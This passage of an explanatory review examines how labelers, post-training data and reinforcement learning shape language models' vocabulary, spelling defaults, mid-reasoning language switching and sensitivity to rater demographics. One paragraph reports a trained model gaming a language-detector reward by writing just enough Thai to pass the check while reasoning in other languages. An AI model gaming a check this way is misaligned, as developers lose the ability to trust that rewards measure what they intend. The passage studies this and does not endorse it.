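The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. No word gained more from Llama's post-training, yet where the richer version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word stuck out to participants. Similarly, in a smaller rating experiment in their 2024 study, 201 participants recruited from India showed no clear preference overall but disliked abstracts that opened with "delve". India is one of the places where "delve into" is most frequent in the news, so a word's popularity in a country does not reliably predict whether raters there will reward it in a chatbot's answer.

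Both experiments took place after chatbots had made these words familiar and, to many people, suspicious. The labelers who rated answers for the first version of ChatGPT in 2022 had no such experience, and nobody can now recruit a group whose tastes chatbots haven't influenced. A null or negative result from later raters therefore doesn't show that the original labelers were indifferent to these words.

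The words that chatbots overuse have also changed over time. When Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing test with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They say the changes may be due to deliberate intervention by OpenAI, a reaction by labelers, or differences in method.

### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

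Chooi looked for stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Remotasks cut off its Nigerian workers in March 2024. If Nigerians had helped to train the first model but not the second, post-training should have pushed only the first toward Nigerian English. Chooi skipped Llama 3, which came out about six weeks after the cutoff, because Nigerians could still have worked on it.

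The study used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). All four models answered the same two sets of test questions, and each model's answers contained between 220,000 and 260,000 bigrams. Chooi compared this text with the written part of the Nigerian section of the International Corpus of English (about 400,000 words) and with a sample of several million words from the Corpus of Contemporary American English.

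The comparison works on distributions. Each collection of text becomes a list of bigrams with the share of the total that each one makes up. To compare two such lists, P and Q, one first averages them into a third, M = (P + Q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/M(i)],

where the sums run over all bigrams i. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this number. It is 0 when the two collections use every bigram equally often and 1 when they have no bigram in common.

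A raw distance between a chatbot's answers and a Nigerian corpus means little, because it depends on topic and format as well as dialect. Chooi therefore used difference-in-differences, which economists often apply when they can't run an experiment. The method subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group, assuming that everything else affected both groups equally. Here the treatment is post-training with Nigerian labelers. For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to Nigerian English from the distance to American English. A larger difference means that the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

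| Model | Distance to American English | Distance to Nigerian English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

Both base models have the same gap. Post-training widened it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, 0.0049, and it is in the direction Hern's theory predicts.

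In the abstract, Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English. In absolute terms, the model moved away from it, from 0.6913 to 0.6946. The gap grew because Llama 2 moved twice as far from American English (0.0066, against 0.0033). Llama 3.1 moved much further from both varieties, by 0.0176 from Nigerian English and 0.0160 from American. Post-training made both models less like either corpus. This is unsurprising, since few people write with a chatbot's numbered lists and cheerful introductions, but it is very different from a model picking up its labelers' dialect.

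The estimated effect, 0.0049, is also very small. The two base models, which had similar training and answered identical questions, are 0.6062 apart, more than 120 times that amount. Most bigrams are rare, so any two samples of this size will share only some of them. A different random sample of answers would therefore give slightly different distances. The paper reports the distances without error ranges, so it is hard to judge whether 0.0049 is more than noise.

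A more serious problem is that both base models are closer to the Nigerian corpus than to the American one, even though they learned mostly from web text dominated by American English. Something other than dialect must explain this. Genre is a likely cause, and Chooi names it as a key limitation. The very unequal sizes of the two corpora may also contribute.

Subtracting the base model's gap removes a genre effect only if that effect stays constant, and post-training changes the genre a model writes in. If the Nigerian corpus contained more formal exposition and the American one more storytelling, a chat model that Meta had trained to explain things formally would move toward the Nigerian corpus, relative to the American one, even if every labeler were American.

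The bigrams behind the result support this explanation. Chooi ranked them by how characteristic they were of both the Nigerian corpus and Llama 2's post-training. The top ten include "of the", "should be", "such as" and "by the", which are typical of expository prose anywhere. The corresponding American list includes "I was", "and then" and "like a", which sound like fiction or memoir.

The lists also differ in contractions, with "it is" and "is not" on the Nigerian side and "it's a" and "it's not" on the American. Chooi connects this with work on Nigerian English that describes a preference for formal language as a mark of education. Most Nigerians learn English at school, where teachers stress formality. The evidence on usage is mixed, however, and Chooi cites a 2018 survey in which 87% of students at one Nigerian institution used contractions in their writing.

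Chooi also considers whether post-training makes every model more formal, and rules this out because Llama 3.1 moved toward contractions while Llama 2 moved away from them. A simpler explanation is still possible, that Meta wanted a friendlier assistant in 2024 than in 2023 and changed its guidelines or example answers accordingly. Because contractions separate formal from informal English in every country, a feature that separates Nigerian formal writing from American formal writing would make a much better test.

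The counts for "delve" itself are, at most, weak evidence against the theory. Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian labelers, used the word more than Llama 2 did. The word occurs in 2 bigrams from the Llama 3.1 base model and 12 from the chat model, compared with 1 and 7 for Llama 2. Chooi notes that the proportional increase is larger for Llama 2, about eightfold against sixfold, but declines to draw a strong conclusion from so few cases.

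Finally, the design depends on who Meta's labelers were, which nobody outside the companies knows. Chooi considers it "highly likely" that Meta used Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of Scale. Even if Meta did use Scale, Scale had workers in many countries, and Nigerians could have done much of the work on Llama 2 or none of it. Meta could also have trained Llama 3.1 partly on ratings it collected before March 2024. Because Kenyan and Pakistani workers lost access at the same time, the method could not separate a Nigerian effect from a Kenyan one.

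Some of this can be fixed with existing data. Chooi proposes repeating the comparison with Kenyan and Philippine English. If the theory is right, Kenyan English should show a similar drift and Philippine English should not, because Remotasks stayed in the Philippines. New Zealand English could be a further check, since few New Zealanders are likely to have labeled data for Llama. If the gap between the two generations of Llama were equally large for New Zealand English, labelers would not be the explanation.

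### American forms in post-training data

Spelling allows a different kind of test, because the differences between national standards are well documented. Schools, courts and newspapers in Nigeria, India and many other former British colonies use British spelling. If labelers' writing in those countries strongly influenced models, post-training should make "colour" and "organise" more likely. Filipino labelers would have the opposite effect, since Philippine English descends from American English.

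Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, assembled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, mostly spellings such as "color" and "colour" but also different words such as "elevator" and "lift". They counted these forms in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms were the majority in every dataset, making up 76% of 28.9 million occurrences overall and 81% in the data for preference training, reward models and safety.

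American spellings also lead in all six pretraining collections that the researchers checked, so the imbalance begins before post-training. But it appears to be stronger in the post-training data, where the American form's share averages about 89% across the spelling pairs, compared with 73% to 87% in the pretraining collections.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared how models handle American and British spelling, using pairs of short sentences that differ only in one spelling, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They kept only pairs that the model splits into the same number of tokens, and measured how improbable each sentence was under the model. The British spelling was less probable under all ten models they tested, a base and a post-trained model from each of five families. In every family, the difference was larger after post-training.

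| Model family | Extra cost of British spelling, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

The numbers are differences in negative log-likelihood per token, where zero would mean no preference. The Llama models in the table are the same 8-billion-parameter pair that Chooi used. Post-training shifted both StableLM and Falcon toward American English, although StableLM's developer is British and Falcon's is in the United Arab Emirates.

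This is the clearest evidence against the idea that post-training gives models the English of a workforce in former British colonies. But Nayeem and Rafiei did not test Nigerian English, and they say that isolating the contribution of post-training would require a controlled experiment. Spelling may also be the part of a labeler's English least likely to reach a model. A client can require American spelling with one line in the guidelines, and a spell-checker will enforce it. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators from countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria who felt constrained by quality rules that followed Western norms. Such rules might remove "colour" but leave "delve". Raters can also hardly favor British spelling if every answer they see uses American spelling.

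The figures for public datasets also may not apply to data that developers buy from vendors. Language models wrote much of the public material. OpenHermes 2.5, one of the 21 datasets, is presented as synthetic. The highest American share, 90%, is in WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which is also model-written. The lowest, 65%, is in Dolly, which employees of the American company Databricks wrote by hand. Other sets come from Reddit users or volunteers. Paid workers following a client's confidential guidelines may write quite differently from any of these groups. The sample also doesn't include Meta's own data for Llama.

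The audit's closest equivalent to vendor data is a handful of preference datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic released, with American shares between 73% and 80%. One of them contains the Reddit summaries that OpenAI's largely American and Filipino labelers compared in 2020. Because those labelers mostly chose between texts that others, usually models, had written, the American share in such a dataset reflects the spelling of the texts they compared and does not show which spelling they preferred.

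Public data is therefore reasonable evidence about openly developed models that train on it. For a commercial reasoning model, the increased preference for American English after post-training is more useful evidence, because it comes from the models themselves and holds regardless of what their private data contained.

### The same favorites in other languages

GPT-4.1-mini overuses words with similar meanings in many languages, which would be surprising if the overuse came from one variety of English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave the model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with the same meaning were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of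 the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were among the top 200 in 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18.

Nigerian business English can't directly explain why a model overuses the Estonian word for "emphasize", but an indirect explanation is possible. Juzek suggests that multilingual models represent different languages in a shared space of meanings, so a preference learned mainly from English feedback could spread to related words in other languages. English-speaking raters might then still be the origin, but they would have rewarded a manner of writing in which everything is important and needs emphasis. People in many countries might like that when quickly comparing two answers. A liking for emphasis is much too common to identify a workforce, though a dialect word could in principle do so.

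The words that models overuse differ between developers. Juzek ranked English words by how much each model overused them, then measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Haiku but only at 0.46 with the one for Google's Gemini, while the rankings for different versions of GPT-4.1 correlated at 0.91 or higher. Surge AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, so sharing a vendor is evidently not enough to give models the same vocabulary.

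## Why reasoning models switch languages while they think

In January 2025, users of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, began posting examples of it working partly in Chinese on questions they had asked in English. One user wrote that their conversation had five or more messages, none of them in Chinese. TechSpot gathered reports of o1 using Chinese, Persian and other languages on tasks ranging from simple counting to complex problems. The final answers were in English.

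Researchers call this language mixing, or code-switching. The posts show that it happened but not how often, because people share screenshots when something odd appears. ChatGPT also displayed a model-written summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full trace, so users couldn't tell how much of the trace was in Chinese, or whether the model writing the summary had added some of the Chinese they saw.

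### Chinese labelers and the rival explanations

Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that the switches to Chinese came from the labeling supply chain. He wrote on X that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy PhD-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding from outside labeling companies. He added that "many of these data providers are based in China" because of cost and the availability of experts.

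OpenAI has used data of this kind. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert-level questions, spending about two hours on each, and OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar requests. The article's account of the project doesn't give these people's country, so it doesn't connect the data to Chinese vendors.

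In its simplest form, Xiao's explanation also requires that some Chinese text remained in the data that vendors delivered, perhaps in workers' notes or drafts. OpenAI presumably ordered answers in English, and an expert in Shanghai who writes in English may leave some unusual phrasing but no Chinese characters.

Pretraining is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek writes that its base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text, which "might be the cause" of R1-Zero's language mixing. Pretraining accounts for more of the languages that o1's users reported than Chinese vendors do, because web text contains Persian as well as Chinese. But pretraining alone doesn't explain why switching became conspicuous only with reasoning models.

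Another theory, which the engineer Rohan Paul suggests in Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?*, is that certain languages may express a problem in fewer tokens. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face compared this with his own preference for doing mathematics in Chinese, where each digit is a single syllable. But a model that writes the numeral "7" saves no tokens by switching to Chinese, and a reward for correct answers alone gives it no direct reason to be brief.

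Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may also matter because it gives a correct trace in three languages the same reward as one in plain English. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told reporters that a model doesn't know languages are different and that "it's all just text to it". This would explain why nothing stopped o1 from switching languages, but not why it switched to Chinese in particular.

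Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wondered whether American companies were using open datasets and models from China. DeepSeek-R1 came out after the first posts about o1 switching languages, so its reasoning traces cannot be the source of that behavior, but older Chinese material could be.

OpenAI offered no explanation when the reports appeared. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said that outsiders could not confirm any theory about such an opaque system. The theories are also compatible, because pretraining could supply the languages, example answers could make switching more or less common, and reinforcement learning could then amplify it.

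### How often models switch at each stage of training

Researchers can study models whose developers release several versions. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested two Chinese model families on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, in both Chinese and English. They counted a switch wherever the text changed language, ignoring formulas, variable names and other notation that both languages share.

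| Model | Training | Chinese prompts with a switch | Switches per Chinese prompt | English prompts with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.4% |
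| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR without SFT | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |

The Qwen models switched languages less after SFT and RLHF, the stages that labelers influence most directly. Li and colleagues suggest that people write example answers in one language and that raters reward answers that stay in it. If so, labelers usually suppress language mixing, and Xiao's explanation requires an exception.

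Language mixing then increased sharply in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. A model has more chances to switch in a longer trace, but length explains only a small part of the increase. The preview model wrote about 1,580 tokens per Chinese problem, compared with 672 for the instruct model. If the instruct model had kept switching at the same rate over traces as long as the preview model's, about 20% of problems would have contained a switch, far below the preview model's 77.4%.

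Almost all of this switching was from Chinese into English, so the best-documented case of language mixing runs in the opposite direction to o1's. The preview model switched on only 3 of the 500 English problems (0.6%). Most of the switches were brief. English made up about 4% of the text the preview model wrote for Chinese problems, often as a technical term or a stock phrase such as "Final Answer".

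The DeepSeek models fit the pattern less well. R1-Zero should be the clearest test of RLVR because it had no SFT stage, and DeepSeek reported that it mixed languages. Yet Li and colleagues found switches in only 10.9% of its answers to Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1. They suggest that the cause may be their decoding method, which always took the model's most probable next token, whereas ordinary use involves some random choice. They also queried the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosting companies, and hosts can configure the same model differently.

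The result also depends on how mixing is measured. R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, but it wrote 0.82% of its text in the language not used in the prompt, compared with 0.38% for R1. It seems to have stayed in the other language longer after each switch. Even so, R1-Zero gives little support to the idea that RLVR alone produces frequent mixing. Li and colleagues call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary because the models they compared also differ in other training.

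To look at the process more directly, they tested successive versions of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, as it went through RLVR, this time on problems in English. The share of answers containing a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps, with some dips along the way. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests each is based on just 64 answers.

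The training algorithm explains how such a rise can occur. For each question, it samples a group of answers and gives answer i the score

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely, including every word in them. At the start, the small model's mixed answers had an average reward of 0.438, compared with 0.281 for its single-language answers and 0.320 for all answers together. Because the mixed answers were above average, training reinforced their language along with their mathematics. This would happen even if the Chinese words contributed nothing and just tended to appear in better answers. By step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.555 for the mixed ones, but they made up only 14% of the total, and at the next test there were none.

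### Whether switching helps

Li and colleagues tested whether switching languages helped the model by preventing it from switching. They blocked all tokens from other languages, so QwQ-32B-Preview had to answer Chinese problems entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems.

On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the gaokao, China's college entrance examination, blocking language switches in the same way raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model is better at these questions in Chinese, because they appear mostly in Chinese on the web, but still switches into English out of a habit that helps on average.

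The loss on MATH500 may also come from token blocking itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a model away from what it would otherwise have written may reduce accuracy. If the model has learned to write "wait" before it checks a step, a ban on English also removes that cue. A fairer comparison would be to train a model to reason well in Chinese only, or to block an equal number of ordinary Chinese words.

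Individual switches helped about as often as they hurt. At each point where the model switched, or where both languages were likely, Li and colleagues compared the final answer with and without a switch. In one set of 2,144 such points from MATH500, the switch made no difference at 1,699, corrected a wrong answer at 241 and spoiled a right one at 204. Changing a single word can change everything the model writes afterwards, so some answers would improve and others would get worse by chance alone.

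Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the gaokao questions. Each gaokao test set contained only about 24 questions, so the second gain is less than one question per set. These results support the claim that switching sometimes helps and that the model's own timing is far from ideal, which is weaker than Li and colleagues' description of language mixing as "a deliberate strategy".

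Developers can also mix languages in the training problems. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes RLVR on specialist questions that each combine English with a second language. Models trained on these questions did better in the second language than models trained on English questions, second-language questions or a blend of the two sets. They did about as well in English. Mixing can therefore be useful, though this doesn't mean that spontaneous mixing is useful too.

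### Rewards for staying in one language

Developers can also train models not to mix languages. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1's reinforcement learning, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language.

Suppose a developer adds this number to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct answer with the 900-word trace then earns 1.9, a correct one in a single language earns 2, and a wrong one in a single language earns 1. Accuracy affects the reward much more than language does. But when every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of language, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference into a strong signal. Training therefore pushes hardest toward one language on problems the model can already solve.

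Rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but the model somewhat less accurate. Li and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning. But accuracy may have dropped only because R1 was being trained for consistency as well as correct answers, and almost any rule about how a model must write its trace could have a similar effect.

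Nvidia penalized language switching more harshly in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). During preference training, if a prompt was entirely in English but the answer or its reasoning contained non-English tokens, the developers gave the response a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch. This penalty targets the kind of switching that o1's users noticed.

Models can also satisfy such a rule without serving its purpose. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a method that combined a language detector with a stronger model that rewarded good reasoning. The trained model often wrote poor Thai filled with Chinese and English words. It apparently used just enough Thai to pass the detector and otherwise relied on the languages it reasoned better in.

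These rewards make it hard to infer what data a model was trained on from how often it switches languages. If a model never switches, its training data may have contained no Chinese, or its developer may have penalized any use of it. If one company's model mixes languages more than another's, the cause may be a missing penalty rather than a difference between their labelers. DeepSeek and Nvidia have published their rules, but OpenAI has not said whether it used such a rule for o1.

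### Evidence from more languages and newer models

Most of this research concerns Chinese and English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) draws on 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models, with prompts in 23 languages and subjects that included moral questions. When a model mixed languages, most of the trace was usually in English, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese.

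Arabic, Hindi and Thai are unrelated to one another and to Chinese, and each has its own script. Bilingual people tend to mix languages that they and their neighbors speak, so a habit copied from labelers would be a strange explanation for a model reasoning in Chinese about a Thai question. Lin and Jurgens compare the models to people who switch to a language they know better when they struggle in another. The models often quoted part of the question in its original language and then reasoned about it in English or Chinese, probably the languages most common in their training text.

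They also used a statistical model to relate switching to correct answers, allowing for differences between models, languages and questions. Answers were more often correct when the words in the second language had the right meaning, and less often correct when switches came in irregular bursts. Neither the naturalness of the mixture nor the number of switches was significantly related to correctness in these traces. In a larger set of traces from models that Lin and Jurgens had trained further, however, dense switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and a model that is already failing on a problem may switch more as a result.

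Lin and Jurgens left English prompts, which seldom lead to switching, out of their switching statistics, so there is still little evidence about switches from English to other languages, the kind that surprised o1's users. One recent measurement comes from OpenAI's own models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, examined the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex before its release in February 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

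The foreign words usually made sense in context as substitutes for English ones. They were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. The passage does not identify the languages or give a cause. The figure also does not count words from languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish or Vietnamese.

A change of labelers could in principle produce a 34-fold increase within half a year. Longer reinforcement learning or a weaker language penalty could do the same, and either more plausibly explains why the words multiply when a model is stuck in a loop. An expert's written answer is unlikely to teach a model to use Chinese at such moments. Li and colleagues saw something similar in QwQ-32B-Preview, which sometimes switched languages completely after failing to find a solution, and often still failed.

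### Why open models cannot settle the case of o1

Two observations fit Xiao's explanation, but they fit the rival explanations too. Chinese was prominent among the languages that o1's users reported, but it is also one of the most common languages in the text that models learn from. And although labs began buying large amounts of expert reasoning data at about the time they began building reasoning models, large-scale RLVR arrived in the same period.

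Chinese labelers could explain some of the language switching, but not all of it. Chinese vendors do not explain the switches into Persian, and expert answers to doctoral questions are not an obvious reason for a model to switch languages while counting.

DeepSeek and Qwen models can't show how much annotators contribute to language switching. Their developers pretrained them heavily on Chinese and are likely to have used at least some Chinese-speaking annotators, so any Chinese in their traces could come from either source. These models also mostly switch into English, which is hard to square with a simple labeler theory. If the annotators' first language determined the language of reasoning, a model from a Chinese company should rarely leave Chinese when the question is in Chinese. English terms and stock phrases from pretraining or from other models' outputs seem a better explanation.

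An open model from the United States would be a closer match for o1, but such models often learn from the outputs of Chinese models. The team behind Olmo 3 filtered its teacher models' reasoning traces for Chinese characters. Without that filter, Olmo 3 might have reasoned partly in Chinese even if none of its labelers were Chinese. A version of Llama, an American base model, did pick up language mixing after training on R1's outputs, and it switched languages on 23.6% of the Chinese problems.

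### How the language of the first examples could matter

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces. Suppose training samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions, or 16,000 in total. If the model mixes languages once in 100,000 answers, the samples will probably contain no mixed answers, so training can't reinforce mixing. If it mixes once in 100 answers, the samples will contain about 160. Seed examples, the traces a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins, could determine which of these rates it starts with.

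The seed examples could also affect how often a model mixes languages at the end of training. For example, one copy of a model might mix languages in 1% of its answers after seeing the seed examples, and another in 0.01%. If reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of mixing by 400 in both, the first will end up mixing in about 80% of its answers and the second in about 4%. Reinforcement learning would have caused nearly all of the increase in both copies, but the difference between them would come entirely from the seed examples. In this sense Xiao could be right about the origin of o1's Chinese even if RLVR made it common enough to notice.

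*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) provides a partial parallel. It studied models that solved mathematics problems sometimes in Python code and sometimes in ordinary prose. During reinforcement learning, the models switched almost entirely to prose. Their scores rose on tests where prose had been more accurate before training and fell on one where code had been more accurate. If the same happens with languages, training could lead a model to use the language that works best overall even where it works badly, much as QwQ-32B-Preview used English on the gaokao questions.

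The third habit that Li and colleagues describe gives the seed theory some direct support. They found that QwQ-32B-Preview often wrote phrases such as "wait a minute" in English in the middle of Chinese reasoning, and suggest that such mixed-language formats may come from SFT examples that contained them. Training examples can also affect switching without showing it. Lin and Jurgens trained three models on small sets of tasks in seven languages and found that translation exercises most consistently changed how the models mixed languages while reasoning. English answers by Chinese experts could conceivably have an indirect effect too, though unlike translation exercises, they don't explicitly pair two languages.

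DeepSeek's experience shows the limits of the theory. DeepSeek chose readable seed examples for *DeepSeek-R1* partly because R1-Zero's answers had mixed languages, but the new model still often mixed them during the reinforcement learning that followed, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. DeepSeek therefore added the language reward. A developer whose vendors delivered flawless English might have had the same problem.

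To separate the two influences, researchers could train copies of one base model on seed traces that have the same content but come from experts with different first languages. They would then put every copy through identical reinforcement learning without a language penalty. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and Jurgens ran this experiment. OpenAI could start with a simpler check for o1 by looking for Chinese text in the expert data it bought.

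## Experiments that vary who gives feedback, or in what language

It is easier to train copies of one model on different people's ratings than on their reasoning traces. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They grouped the ratings by the raters' gender, politics and ethnicity, and trained separate copies of the same models on each group's ratings.

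### Separate models for separate groups of raters

The prompts all concerned gender and came from public collections that researchers use to test models for bias and harmful behavior. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. All participants received the same definitions of the scales, in English or German.

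Ali and colleagues then estimated how each trait was related to the ratings, holding the other traits constant. They write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds, and the gap in percentage points is smaller. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that about 45% of men agree. The last column of the table shows the other gaps converted in the same way.

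| Raters compared | Scale | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black, with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
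| Aged 51–60, with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |
| Germans, with Americans | All five scales | 0.86 to 1.08 | 46% to 52% (not significant) |

The first seven rows show the only significant results among 70 coefficients. Chance alone would produce three or four. The two results for conservatives are the least certain.

For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues used DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including one small reasoning model. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

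Averaged over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black people's ratings was 0.046. Each gap means that about five more answers in a hundred passed the test. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

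This is direct evidence that changing the raters can change a model, but the reason for the gaps is less clear. Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. DPO learns from pairs of answers, so a rater who is equally generous to both does not change which one is preferred. Either the groups also disagreed about which answers were better, or the conversion of ratings into pairs made generosity affect which answers were preferred. In the second case, the preferred answers may have included weaker ones that stricter raters would have rejected.

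Less consistent ratings could also weaken training. Conservatives agreed with one another about toxicity slightly less than liberals did, but Black raters agreed with one another more than White raters did, so inconsistency does not explain both gaps.

The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's own standard of emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time. If its standard is closer to that of White liberals, the experiment still shows that the models differ, but not that one group taught emotional awareness better.

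The consistency across seven models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all seven learned from the same ratings. Each participant judged five answers at random, so the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings per scale. An equally large set of ratings from White participants would probably cover mostly different answers. Part of the 0.046 gap could come from this difference in answers, or from the particular people who took part. Comparing two random groups of White raters would show how large a gap arises without any demographic difference, but Ali and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

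### German and American raters

The result most relevant to labeling supply chains, reported only in the supplement, is that German participants did not differ significantly from Americans on any of the five scales. The largest gap was that Germans were somewhat less likely to agree that an answer was helpful. Ali and colleagues did not train separate German and American models, so their experiment does not directly test whether a rater's country affects a model.

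The ratings don't rule out a modest country effect. For toxicity, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 1.08 for the odds ratio, which includes a gap as large as the one between men and women. Germany and the United States are also wealthy Western countries, and comparing Americans with Filipinos, for example, might give quite different results.

The country estimate compares Germans and Americans of the same age, gender, politics and ethnicity, but two real workforces would rarely match on these traits. If a vendor moved a project to a country where its workers were more conservative, the ratings could change even if nationality had no effect.

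### Who rates, compared with how developers use the ratings

In the same study, decisions about how to process the ratings had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 0.084 |
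| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or only unanimous cases | 0.203 |

GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier that scores answers in groups. For that row, Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Training on all the toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Training on the majority vote for each answer lowered it by 0.158, and training only on answers whose raters all agreed lowered it by 0.039. The last result may mostly reflect a lack of data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers and requiring unanimity would leave only about 260. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, though, because averaging each answer's ratings also leaves one label per answer, as a majority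 vote does, yet it lowered the score by 0.229. An average keeps some information about a dissenting minority that a majority vote discards.

How a developer handles disagreement between labelers can therefore determine how much a cohort influences the model. If a quarter of labelers find a kind of joke offensive, a majority vote removes their view from every label, while averaging or keeping all the ratings preserves some of it.

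Relative to the effect of training, the choice of raters appears to have a larger effect on emotional awareness. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, more than half of that gain. The gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity. Who gives the ratings may matter most for qualities that training changes only slightly.

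### What people in more countries prefer

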